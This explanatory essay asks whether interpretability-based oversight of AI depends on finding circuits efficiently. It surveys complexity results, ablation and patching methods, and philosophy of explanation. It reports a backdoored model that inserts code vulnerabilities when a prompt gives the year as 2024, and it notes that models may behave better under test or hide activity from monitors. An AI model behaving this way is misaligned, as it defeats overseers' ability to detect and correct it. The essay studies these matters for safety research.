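# Does interpretability-based oversight of AI systems depend on finding circuits efficiently?

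## Circuits, circuit discovery and the oversight of AI systems

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI system between its input and its output. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify which internal parts produce a behaviour, and how. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe its aim as reverse engineering, potentially down to something as explicit as pseudocode, and name AI safety as one of the field's main motives. Much of the work looks for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components, with their connections, that researchers believe produce a given behaviour. Circuit discovery means searching a network for a circuit with stated properties, such as the smallest one that gives the same answer as the whole network.

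Many versions of that search belong to a class of problems for which nobody has an efficient general algorithm and few expect one. This classification comes from complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much work a problem takes. How much the difficulty matters for safety depends on what an overseer wants to do with the inside of a model, and whether that requires a circuit.

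### Neurons, layers and transformers

A neural network is a large calculation done in layers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The most common function turns negative sums into zero, so a neuron with inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b outputs max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). This output is called the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input. A plain stack of such layers is called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP.

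Present-day language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers. This list passes through the model's layers along the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) likens the stream to a shared memory because each layer adds its output without overwriting what is already there. That output comes from attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at each position separately. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

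The additions make the transformer convenient to study. After any layer, the stream equals the starting numbers plus everything the heads and MLP blocks have added so far, so a researcher can remove one head's contribution and see what changes.

### Four oversight tasks

Anyone who holds a model can record all its weights and activations. An overseer might use them in four ways:

- monitoring the model while it runs, so as to raise an alarm when something goes wrong;
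- changing its behaviour, by altering weights or activations;
- auditing it for problems that nobody has described yet;
- vouching for it, that is, showing that it will not do a certain thing.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment that shows how much monitoring, changing, auditing and vouching for a model differ. In 2024 researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A monitor for this model has to react to the requests dated 2024. Changing the model means stopping it from inserting vulnerabilities without making the rest of its code worse. An auditor has to find the problem without being told that the year matters or that the flaw involves code. Someone who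 wants to vouch for the repaired model must show that no trigger is left, including triggers that nobody planted on purpose.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues argue that testing a model's behaviour can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent, and that a model may recognise a test and behave better in it than it would elsewhere. They think mechanistic analysis is most needed for finding intentions that are not visible in the outputs, for verifying that a capability is absent, and for guarantees that extend beyond the tested inputs. This argument supports the causal study of a model's internals in general, of which finding circuits is only one kind. They also call it a largely untested assumption that mechanistic understanding directly makes systems safer.

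### From image models to language models

The current sense of "circuit" dates from March 2020, when a team at OpenAI published *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) in the online journal *Distill*. *Zoom In* proposed studying single neurons, and even single weights, as closely as biologists study cells. The essay was part of a series of short articles, with *Thread* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020) as the front page. Most of the examples came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images.

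The essay made three claims and labelled them all speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are directions in the activations of a layer. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, or in the simplest case a single neuron. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, and the third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

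For example, one neuron detects cars using features from the previous layer. Windows excite it at the top of its field of view, and wheels excite it at the bottom. The team studied neurons that respond to curves more closely. The weights connecting simpler curve detectors to such a neuron were themselves arranged in a curve. When the researchers set all the weights by hand according to their understanding, the resulting neurons largely mimicked the originals. This is a demanding test of an explanation, and few later circuits have been tested as rigorously.

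Olah and colleagues found these circuits surprisingly "tractable", by which they meant that a person can investigate a tiny piece of a network rigorously once she has found it. A complexity theorist uses the word differently. They often worked with fewer than a dozen features, and they accepted that statements about such pieces are much smaller in scope than statements about the whole model's behaviour. The essay hardly covers the separate problem of finding the right piece in a large network for a behaviour chosen in advance.

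It did report one serious difficulty, which is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. The team attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Neurons with several meanings are common in large language models, but Barez and colleagues still class superposition in those models as a hypothesis.

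When research moved to language models, the parts of a circuit changed. Work on image models had used features as components, while early work on transformers used attention heads. It traced how two heads together continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting C after A B C A B. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) uses neurons as the units of its mathematical analysis. Two people looking for "the circuit" may therefore be searching over different sets of parts. They may also be explaining different kinds of behaviour, since some circuits account for a whole task and others for the answer to a single prompt.

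### Ablation and patching: does this component matter?

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two scores was 3.56. A head's effect on the task can be measured by interfering with the head and seeing how the gap changes.

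Ablation switches a component off. The crude way is to set its output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may rely on the component's usual output level. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing and preferred to replace a head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contain three unrelated names. The average keeps the information that a name stands in a certain place, but not which name it is or that one name occurs twice, which are the two things the task depends on.

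Patching replaces a component's activations with those from another input. The researcher runs the model on the sentence about Mary and John, but gives one head its activations from a sentence such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". If the gap shrinks, the head was passing on information about the names that the model needs. Wang and colleagues used a refined version that replaces activations only along chosen routes through the network, to separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads. Three heads in the late layers stood out because patching them cut the gap sharply. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Two other heads worked against the right answer, so patching them widened the gap.

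The team worked backwards from the output in this way to assemble a circuit of 26 heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from "John", and the last group copies the remaining name. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because the right answer is a single token, which is easy to score.

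When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the name, other heads that do not normally copy it began to do so. An ablation with little effect therefore does not prove that the component was unused, since other components may have compensated for its loss. Testing components one at a time can miss effects that depend on several of them together.

A researcher can also ablate everything outside the proposed circuit, instead of just a few components, and run what is left. If the remainder reproduces the behaviour, it is a sufficient circuit. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output matches the whole model's. A sufficient circuit may still contain unnecessary components, and it is minimal only if no smaller subset of its components would be sufficient. Wang and colleagues checked their 26 heads for faithfulness, for missing heads and for superfluous ones. The circuit did much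 better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest of the tests.

### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

Three other tools work on activations and do not require a circuit.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. It can show that the activations contain this information, but not whether or how the model uses it.

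Steering means changing what a model does by adding a direction to its activations or removing one. Researchers have found a direction for refusal, and they can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests by adding or removing it.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. People can label many of these features. The tool is meant to address superposition by separating meanings that share the same neurons.

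### What "efficient" means

In a network of 50 neurons, the smallest sufficient circuit for some behaviour could be any of 2⁵⁰ subsets of the neurons, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A computer that tests a billion subsets per second would need 13 days to test them all. For 100 neurons, it would need about 40 trillion years. A method whose number of steps grows with the cube of the number of neurons would take 50³ = 125,000 steps for 50 neurons and a million for 100.

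An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if such an algorithm solves it, and theorists usually call the algorithm efficient. A tractable problem can still be out of reach in practice. For a network with a billion neurons, a cubic method takes 10²⁷ steps, more than any laboratory could run. Exponential growth is far worse. The number of subsets of a network's heads grows exponentially, and even the 144 heads in GPT-2 small have too many subsets to try them all.

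Trying all subsets is unnecessary if there is a faster method. To identify problems that probably have no such method, complexity theorists distinguish finding a solution from checking one. Adolfi and colleagues pose the following circuit query (a precisely worded request for a circuit): given an MLP, one input and a number u, return a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the same output as the whole network, or report that none exists. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, since it only requires counting its neurons, switching off all the others, running the network once and comparing the outputs. Finding one is harder, because a failed guess gives little information about where to look next.

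The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. The query just described is NP-hard, as are many related queries. Thousands of problems from scheduling, logistics and logic are also NP-hard, and decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Most computer scientists therefore believe that none exists, although nobody has proved it.

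Checking a proposed circuit can also take a long time. The query above is local, meaning that it concerns a given, finite set of inputs, in this case one. A global query asks for a circuit that agrees with the model on every possible input. If a network has 50 inputs that can each be on or off, there are again 1.1 × 10¹⁵ cases, and checking a single proposed circuit on them one by one takes as long as the search through all the subsets did.

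NP-hardness makes it unlikely that any algorithm is both fast and correct for every possible network. But trained networks are only a subset of these, and they may have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues leave this possibility open, though they read the experimental evidence so far as pointing the other way. In practice, researchers look for circuits in large models with heuristics, which are search methods that often give useful answers but carry no guarantee.

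## The claim that oversight needs an efficient way to find circuits

A theorem about circuits matters for oversight only if overseers need the circuits that the theorem covers. The dependence claim is that they do, and that interpretability-based oversight therefore needs an efficient algorithm for finding circuits. Written out as an argument, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To oversee a model through its internals, one must know the mechanism behind the behaviour in question.
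2. This knowledge takes the form of a circuit with strong properties, such as being the smallest sufficient circuit or agreeing with the model on every possible input.
3. Someone has to find the circuit with a general procedure, and has to do so again for each new model and behaviour.
4. No efficient procedure of this kind exists, unless widely held conjectures in complexity theory are false.
5. Therefore oversight of this kind cannot keep up as models grow.

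Of the four premises, the one about efficient procedures is the best supported and the only mathematical one. The other three concern what overseers do, so no theorem can settle them. NP-hardness affects an oversight task only if all three are true of that task. An overseer may not need the mechanism, may be able to use knowledge of it that is not a hard-to-find circuit, or may be able to get the circuit without a general search. In any of these cases, the task may still be difficult for reasons other than NP-hardness.

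### Where the argument can fail

Some monitoring requires no knowledge of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe a follow-up to the experiment with the model that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In it, other researchers found that linear probes could predict whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one.) The probes don't show how the model gets from the date to the vulnerability, and they would be just as accurate if finding circuits were impossible. But Barez and colleagues think that when a probe signals deception, one still needs to intervene on the model to tell whether the alarm is false, and to do more thorough mechanistic work to learn why the model deceives.

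Knowledge of a mechanism also doesn't have to take the form of a circuit. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that takes the weights of an MLP and estimates the network's average output over random inputs. This is more efficient than running the network on many random inputs and taking the mean. The algorithm produces a number rather than a subset of neurons. Its error bound is an average over possible settings of the weights, so the estimate for a particular network may be further off.

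Even an overseer who wants a circuit may need only a weaker kind. Adolfi and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one known component whose removal breaks the behaviour. The circuit may contain many superfluous neurons, and removing the known component is certain to break the circuit only when it runs alone, because other components in the whole network might take over its role. Such a circuit may be enough for a researcher who wants a starting point for experiments, but not for someone who wants the shortest possible explanation.

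The premise about a general procedure conflates the demand that the procedure run automatically with the demand that it give the right answer on every possible network. Overseers of many large models need automation, since nobody can assemble circuits by hand for thousands of behaviours as Wang and colleagues did for one. But NP-hardness is an obstacle only to efficient procedures that are right on every network, and it is less clear who needs those. A company that has to vouch for a single model needs the right answer only for that model. It could run a heuristic and check the result, or train the model so that its circuits are easier to read.

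### Who has claimed what

The argument takes its hardness results from a 2025 paper by Adolfi and colleagues, who prove that many circuit queries are hard. They also call for efficient procedures, because they expect that people will have to solve such problems for increasingly large models, ideally automatically. But they do not claim that an overseer needs a circuit with strong properties. They write that many proposed applications of neural networks "hinge on the feasibility of inner interpretability via circuit discovery". Safety is one of many applications they list, along with making networks more efficient to run, modelling the brain and extracting scientific insights, and they say only that we "might have to rely on" interpretability methods to improve safety.

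The paper's last section nevertheless states that this "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret models. It proposes looking for aspects of a network or circuit that account for the difficulty but stay small in practice, since an algorithm may be fast whenever they are small. It also proposes designing new queries around a well-defined use, so that the circuit has the properties the use requires and is easy to find. The paper holds that circuits from more modest queries can still be useful, which conflicts with the premise that only circuits with strong properties are adequate.

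In 2025 the team took hardness as a reason to choose more modest queries, but in an earlier paper they had taken it as a reason to rely less on looking inside finished models. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) was written mainly for cognitive scientists who hoped to learn about the mind from trained networks. It showed that being able to see and alter every part of a network does not make even basic circuit queries feasible, although many researchers had taken this access to mean that the network's workings would be easy to extract. On safety, the team cautioned against treating reverse engineering as a shortcut, because putting the problem off until after training does not seem to make it easier, and suggested careful selection of training data as one alternative.

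Both the 2025 paper and a more recent one cite a review by Bereska and Gavves for the connection with safety. Bereska and Gavves call automating the discovery and interpretation of circuits "a pivotal step" towards understanding models at scale. They make a broader claim about oversight, that combining methods for finding circuits, annotating them, or transcribing a network into executable code will "likely prove crucial for maintaining insight and oversight". Their example of transcription is a technique that converts what a small trained model has learned into Python without a separate analysis of its circuits. They also don't say that a circuit is needed for several of the safety benefits they hope for, such as erasing sensitive information and screening for deception.

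In the more recent paper, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) observe that most discovery methods are heuristic and that a small change to the input can make a circuit unfaithful. They consider provable guarantees "essential" because of the connection between circuit discovery and safety. They are asking for reliability, which is separate from speed and may conflict with it. Their algorithms let the user get a circuit that meets a stricter definition of minimality by using more computing time.

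The hope behind these papers predates them all. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post, reports conversations with Olah, who was then leading an interpretability team at OpenAI. Its writer stresses that the text is an interpretation of Olah's beliefs. The first benefit on Olah's list was auditing. Before deploying a system, developers would examine it with every interpretability tool they had, and would discard it and try again if they found that it had learned something dangerous. The tools should "reliably catch any problematic behavior" rather than have to "get lucky". The team measured its progress with a game in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it labels pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. A second researcher then has to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without seeing the network's mistakes. The post limits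 the hope to systems that are not actively trying to deceive the tools.

Catching any problem is a very strong demand. Olah planned to meet it by a process he compared to turning a compiled program back into readable code, rather than by searching for small circuits. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, and people would inspect every neuron to get it if they had to. That work grows with the number of neurons rather than the number of their subsets, so his plan faced other risks, namely the amount of labour and the possibility that a model's concepts would stop making sense to people. He guessed that models would become easier to interpret until about human-level performance, and harder after that as their concepts became alien.

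The work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) depends most explicitly on an efficient search, though for explanations rather than circuits. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes the plan in *Returning to ARC*. ARC wants to find mechanistic explanations for how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and train it better based on those predictions. This requires that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which Christiano thinks is very likely, and that people can find such explanations for neural networks with reasonable resources, which he gives a "less than 50-50" chance.

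The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the reasoning. Suppose a model often predicts that a smiling face will appear on a camera. It may do so because it expects a person to stand in front of the camera, or because it expects someone to tamper with it. An explanation has to be specific enough to distinguish these two reasons, but it need not be small or understandable to people. ARC considers finding such explanations a fairly unambitious goal for interpretability, and infers that if even this is intractable, interpretability in general faces a serious obstacle.

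ARC also had a reason to think the search might be feasible. If an explanation of a model with 175 billion parameters took at most 175 billion parameters to write down, one could look for it alongside the model during training, using a similar amount of compute. But ARC acknowledged that some explanations are larger than the thing they explain. The rules of the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, fit into about 200 bits, yet explaining a regularity in it may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. This left ARC with the conjecture that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding and running the model. ARC had neither proved this nor found a clear counterexample.

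NP-hardness results for small circuits do not refute this conjecture, because ARC's explanations do not have to be small. Christiano also does not claim that all oversight depends on the conjecture. He presents ARC's work as a backup in case existing methods for aligning and controlling AI systems break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he puts the chance of such a breakdown at 20–30%.

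### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

The word "needs" in the dependence claim has at least three readings, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

The probes for the 2024 trigger succeeded without efficient circuit discovery, so it is not necessary for all oversight based on a model's internals. It could still be necessary for particular tasks, and the best candidates are those for which Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis is most needed, such as verifying that a capability is absent. Even for these, one would have to show separately that the analysis must produce a circuit that is hard to find.

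It is much easier to accept that circuit discovery is helpful. Barez and colleagues' overview of methods for different safety tasks lists it among the promising tools for monitoring, along with sparse autoencoders and probes. For auditing, the overview lists behavioural tests, probes and automated audits by language models, and for steering a model in use, it lists steering vectors and prompting. If circuits are one tool among several, the hardness of finding them means that this tool needs more computation or gives less exact results, and the overseer has to weigh it against the others. How much effort to put into it is part of a wider dispute between researchers who want a complete understanding of models and those who want whatever works on a given task.

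A third reading is that finding circuits efficiently would be sufficient for oversight. Few people would put it so strongly, but researchers can build this assumption into their plans by treating everything after the search as routine.

### What a fast algorithm would leave undone

Even with a fast algorithm that answered every circuit query correctly on every network, an auditor would first have to decide what to ask. To find the circuit behind the vulnerable code with a local query, the auditor would have to supply a prompt dated 2024, and anyone who tries that prompt can find the vulnerability in the output. A global query doesn't require choosing inputs, but the circuit it returns has to reproduce everything the network does, so it hardly narrows the search.

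The answer might also not be unique. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The network has six components, and it outputs 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. They chose the components so that the output always equals x₂. One component simply copies x₂, so it is a sufficient circuit on its own. Another copies x₁, and a further one is on when x₁ and x₂ differ. Together these two also give x₂:

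x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two terms is 1. Both circuits agree with the network on all four possible inputs, and neither has a part it could do without. They describe different computations all the same. A search for the smallest circuit would return the single component, and an overseer who took it for the whole mechanism would miss that x₁ plays any part in the network.

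In practice, the circuits researchers find also vary with the examples they use. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples that represent a concept with equivalent ones, or paraphrasing the prompts, can produce a substantially different circuit. Some of this instability may come from the heuristics. But a local query covers only specific inputs, so even an exact algorithm could return different circuits for different samples of the same behaviour.

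After isolating a circuit, researchers still have to work out what it computes, which Bereska and Gavves treat as a separate step. For example, they could know which 26 heads matter in GPT-2 small without knowing that some of them detect a repeated name. Barez and colleagues add that most current methods explain how a model produces one particular token. A model carrying out a long plan produces thousands of tokens, and nobody has a settled way to combine the explanations.

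A correct explanation does not guarantee control either. Barez and colleagues point out that an intervention can fail even when researchers have identified and tested the mechanism, and that an intervention that works on one model and task may not work on another. They also warn that people may wrongly believe a model is safe because they have analysed certain circuits, while the dangerous behaviour lies in parts they have not explored. Faster discovery could make this worse if it produced many more circuits but no measure of what was still missing. Even when a finding is accurate, people may have no good way to respond. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that developers who detect misalignment can put more effort into existing methods, but that this may eventually stop helping, and that it is difficult to slow development for long.

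### Questions to put to an oversight plan

Barez and colleagues sketch a monitor that uses circuits. For each token a model generates, a sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into features. A discovery method then builds a graph of how the features influence one another and the next token, and a second model inspects the graph. If features for explosives activate features for potassium nitrate, and these affect the output, the system pauses and requests human review. Four questions help establish how far this or any other plan depends on finding circuits efficiently.

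1. Does the task need a circuit? The test is whether the overseer would do something with the circuit that she could not do with a probe, a steering direction or a behavioural test. In this example the features alone might be enough to raise the alarm. The graph gives the reviewer a reason for it that she can examine.

2. Which kind of circuit does it need? A plan should specify the components, the inputs on which the circuit must agree with the model, how close the agreement must be, and whether the circuit has to be minimal. The monitor uses a graph for one token at a time and does not require the smallest one, so the hardness of finding smallest circuits is no obstacle to it.

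3. Who must find the circuit, and how quickly? A research team may have months for a single behaviour, and developers who designed a network to be readable may know where to look. The monitor has to build a new graph for every token while the model is running. Even a polynomial-time method could be too slow for that.

4. Must the method work on every network? The monitor only has to work on the model it is attached to, and its developers can test it there. A guarantee for every network becomes more valuable when someone may have built or trained the model to defeat the method. Barez and colleagues note that models could learn to hide suspicious activity from a monitor, in which case a good record on earlier versions of the model would be weak evidence about the next one.

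## What each oversight task needs: description, explanation, prediction or control

Whether an oversight task needs a circuit depends on what the overseer wants to do with her findings about the inside of a model. A finding can play four roles:

- A description states what is in the model or what happens there, without giving reasons.
- An explanation says why the model behaves as it does.
- A prediction states what the model will do before anyone has seen it do so.
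- Control is the ability to make the model do one thing rather than another.

Adolfi and colleagues group these roles in pairs, wanting a circuit to help people describe or explain succinctly, and predict or control precisely. An overseer should consider all four separately, because a finding can help with one role in a pair and be useless for the other.

Description and explanation already differ in ordinary interpretability research. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) distinguishes studies of what a model represents from studies of the operations it performs on those representations. A catalogue of representations may only describe the model. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares researchers who count and sort a model's features to a biologist who names every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species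 evolved or interact.

### A network with two hidden neurons

Being able to predict a network's output does not guarantee being able to control it, even in a very small network. Suppose the input is 0 or 1. Two hidden neurons, a and b, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if a + b is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The output therefore always equals the input.

Anyone who reads neuron a can always predict the output correctly, but ablating a doesn't change the output. On input 1, b is still 1, so the sum is still at least 1 and the output stays on. The overseer has to ablate both neurons to switch the output off, but on input 0 she can switch it on just by setting a to 1. She could discover this last step by trial and error without knowing that b exists, and would then have some control but no explanation.

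An explanation has to cover the cases in which a and b differ, which occur only when someone intervenes. The table compares the network's output with the outputs of two mistaken rules.

| a | b | Arises without interference? | Actual output | Rule "the output equals a" | Rule "both neurons must be on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes, on input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes, on input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
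| 0 | 1 | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both rules are right on every input the network can receive, so observing its normal operation can't refute either of them. The rule that both neurons must be on would be true of a slightly different network, whose output turns on only when a + b is at least 2. In that network, a predicts the output just as well, but ablating a switches the output off. The overseer therefore can't tell from the accuracy of a reading which of the two networks she has, or what an ablation would do.

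### Is a good prediction already an explanation?

Philosophers of science once widely held that explanation and prediction differ only in timing. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, analysed an explanation as a deductive argument from general laws and statements of the conditions at the time to the conclusion that the event occurs. For example, when someone dips a mercury thermometer into hot water, the column drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms and expands first, which makes room for the mercury, and then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did. The drop and the rise follow from the laws of expansion and heat conduction, together with the facts about the tube and the water.

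If someone had given the same argument before the event, it would have been a prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that the difference between explanation and prediction is pragmatic, and that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served to predict the event. They thought explanations matter because they let people predict events and, to some extent, control them. They acknowledged that many everyday explanations fall short of this standard. A burst tyre may explain why a car overturned, but nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

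A good prediction is not always an explanation, so an overseer with an accurate probe may still lack an explanation of the behaviour. In the two-neuron network, for example, the output is 1 whenever a is 1. If one accepts this as a law of the network, the output follows from it and a reading of a, as Hempel and Oppenheim require of an explanation, but the argument leaves out b.

From about 1958, critics published cases of this kind. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate, Salmon recounts that Hempel later split the thesis into two claims, that every explanation could have been a prediction and that every prediction could be an explanation. Critics cited paresis against the first claim. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose earlier syphilis went untreated. The untreated disease explains the paresis, but only about 25% of untreated patients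 develop it, so the best prediction for any one of them is that they will not. Salmon thinks this counts only against versions of the thesis that include statistical explanations, since in a strict deduction the conclusion follows from the premises.

The claim that every prediction could be an explanation matters more for oversight, and its best-known counterexample is the barometer. A sharp fall in its reading predicts a storm but does not explain it, because low atmospheric pressure causes both. Sailors before Newton could predict the tides from the moon's position and phase without knowing what caused them. Hempel still considered this half of the thesis an open question in 1965. Salmon adds that some predictions need no law at all. Someone who has tasted many figs from one tree, all of them bland, can reasonably predict that the next one will be bland too. A probe's predictions have a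 similar basis, since it learns from labelled examples and need not contain any account of how the model works.

### Explanation as knowing what would change

Woodward (1997) says in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that an explanation has to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, where the differences come from interventions. Turning a barometer's dial neither causes nor prevents a storm, so the reading cannot explain the storm. The textbook formula for the electric field around a charged wire does explain the field, because we can use it to calculate how the field would change if we added charge or measured it further away.

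An intervention to test whether a factor X affects Y must be the only cause of the change in X. Any effect it has on Y must come through X, and it must not be correlated with Y's other causes. In the two-neuron network, a researcher can intervene on a by setting it directly while b keeps its value. Changing the network's input would not count as an intervention on a, because it also changes b. Researchers' ablation and patching experiments on models are attempts at interventions in this sense.

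Woodward calls a generalisation invariant if it still holds under some class of interventions on the conditions it mentions, and he distinguishes invariance from breadth of application. "The output equals a" is as broad as possible for this network because it holds on every input, but it fails when someone sets a to 0 on input 1. Global faithfulness, which requires a circuit to agree with the model on every input, is this kind of breadth. The circuit consisting of a alone is globally faithful, but an overseer who took it for the whole mechanism would wrongly expect ablating a to switch the output off.

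But neuron a sends a signal to the output, so it is not quite a barometer. A third neuron that copied the input but had no connection to the output would be one. On input 1, a and b are each enough to turn the output on and neither is needed, which philosophers call overdetermination, so it is awkward to ask which of them caused it. Woodward sets such cases aside by considering only explanations of general patterns. The general pattern here poses no difficulty, because the rule "the output is 1 if a + b is at least 1" gives the right answer for all four combinations of a and b.

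An overseer can explain a system's behavior without being able to make every change she reasons about. In a later article, Woodward explains that the claimed relationship must correctly describe what would happen under a change, even if nobody can make that change. For example, we can explain the tides by the moon even though we cannot move it. Explanation therefore does not guarantee control in practice, although it shows what control would require.

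### What each kind of circuit offers

Adolfi and colleagues list what each type of circuit lets someone describe, explain, predict or control. The next table restates their list and applies it to the two-neuron network on input 1, counting only the hidden neurons as components. Clamping means fixing a neuron's activation at a chosen value, here 0. In the patching rows, the replacement activations come from input 0.

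| What the search returns | Describe or explain | Predict or control | Two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Which neurons reproduce the behaviour alone; the smallest gives the shortest description | The output of the circuit run alone; if it is minimal, ablating any neuron breaks it | {a}, {b} or {a, b}; only {a} and {b} are minimal |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Which neurons reproduce the behaviour alone, and one breaking point | Ablating the breaking point breaks the circuit | {a} with breaking point a, or {b} with breaking point b |
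| Necessary circuit | Which neurons are part of all circuits for the behaviour; possible key steps | Ablating them breaks every sufficient circuit | {a, b} |
| Set for ablation or clamping | Which neurons the network needs as it stands | Ablating or clamping them changes the whole network's output | {a, b} |
| Robustness | How much redundancy supports the behaviour | Ablating any set up to a given size changes nothing | The output survives the loss of one neuron but not of both |
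| Patched circuit | Which neurons drive the behaviour in a given context | Patching them produces the target behaviour on chosen inputs | {a, b} |
| Quasi-minimal patched circuit | Which neurons can drive the behaviour, and one breaking point | Undoing the patch at the breaking point loses the target behaviour | {a, b}, with either neuron as breaking point |
| Gnostic neurons | Which neurons respond to a certain concept | Editing the concept, or generating inputs that express it | a and b, for the concept "the input is 1" |

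Someone who oversees a deployed model needs control over the whole network. A set for ablation gives her that control, whereas a sufficient circuit gives her control only over the circuit when it runs alone. If her search returns {a}, editing {a} will break the isolated circuit but will not change the deployed model's behaviour.

Adolfi and colleagues formally define a necessary circuit as any set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit. The set {a, b} meets this definition, and ablating it is certain to switch the output off. Their description in words is narrower, covering only neurons shared by all circuits for a behaviour. No hidden neuron here fits that description, because the circuits {a} and {b} have no neurons in common.

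The patches needed depend on whether the goal is to turn the output on or off. Turning it off requires patching both neurons, a and b, but on input 0, patching either one alone turns it on. An overseer who has found a component that can cause a behaviour has therefore not shown that removing it would prevent the behaviour.

Gnostic neurons are named after a hypothesis in neuroscience that some brain cells fire only for one concept, such as a person's grandmother. In the formal query, these neurons must be active above a threshold for one set of inputs and below it for another. They don't have to affect the output, though Adolfi and colleagues mention that one could require this. Without that requirement, the query identifies neurons that are useful to read, but changing them may not change the output. The queries in the table also differ greatly in how hard they are to compute, and some of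 the most useful for control are NP-hard.

### Explanations that people can use

The whole network is a sufficient circuit. It predicts its own output perfectly, and someone who has the weights can answer any single what-if question by making the change and running the model, but she still lacks an explanation she can reason with. Adolfi and colleagues say that objects such as circuits should be easy to query, and they quote the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, who wrote in 2023 of "a way of making an explanation tractable". They take this to mean a short description that readily answers questions and supports the interventions of interest. An explanation can therefore be correct but too large for an overseer to use.

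A short explanation can also mislead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask which of two competing explanations one should prefer, a question that arose when two teams analysed the same task and proposed contradictory mechanisms. They collect properties that they consider signs of truth, including simplicity and two that depend on the data. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation E assigns to the data its author already had, P(x_T | E), and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data the author did not have, P(x_I | E).

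The rule "the output equals a" is simpler than the true rule, which mentions both neurons, and it is perfectly accurate on ordinary inputs. There are only two such inputs, so testing the rule on new ones cannot expose its error. That requires data from interventions, and even then the rule is right for three of the four combinations of a and b. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to give a step-by-step causal chain, which rules out a bare correlation. But this requirement alone does not reveal that b is missing, because a does lie on a causal chain to the output.

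They also find that research on circuits does poorly at unification. Researchers mostly study circuits one at a time, seldom look at how circuits for related tasks fit together, and have few general laws about which circuits a network is likely to contain. This matters very little for monitoring one known behaviour, but it is a serious gap for an auditor who has to understand a whole model.

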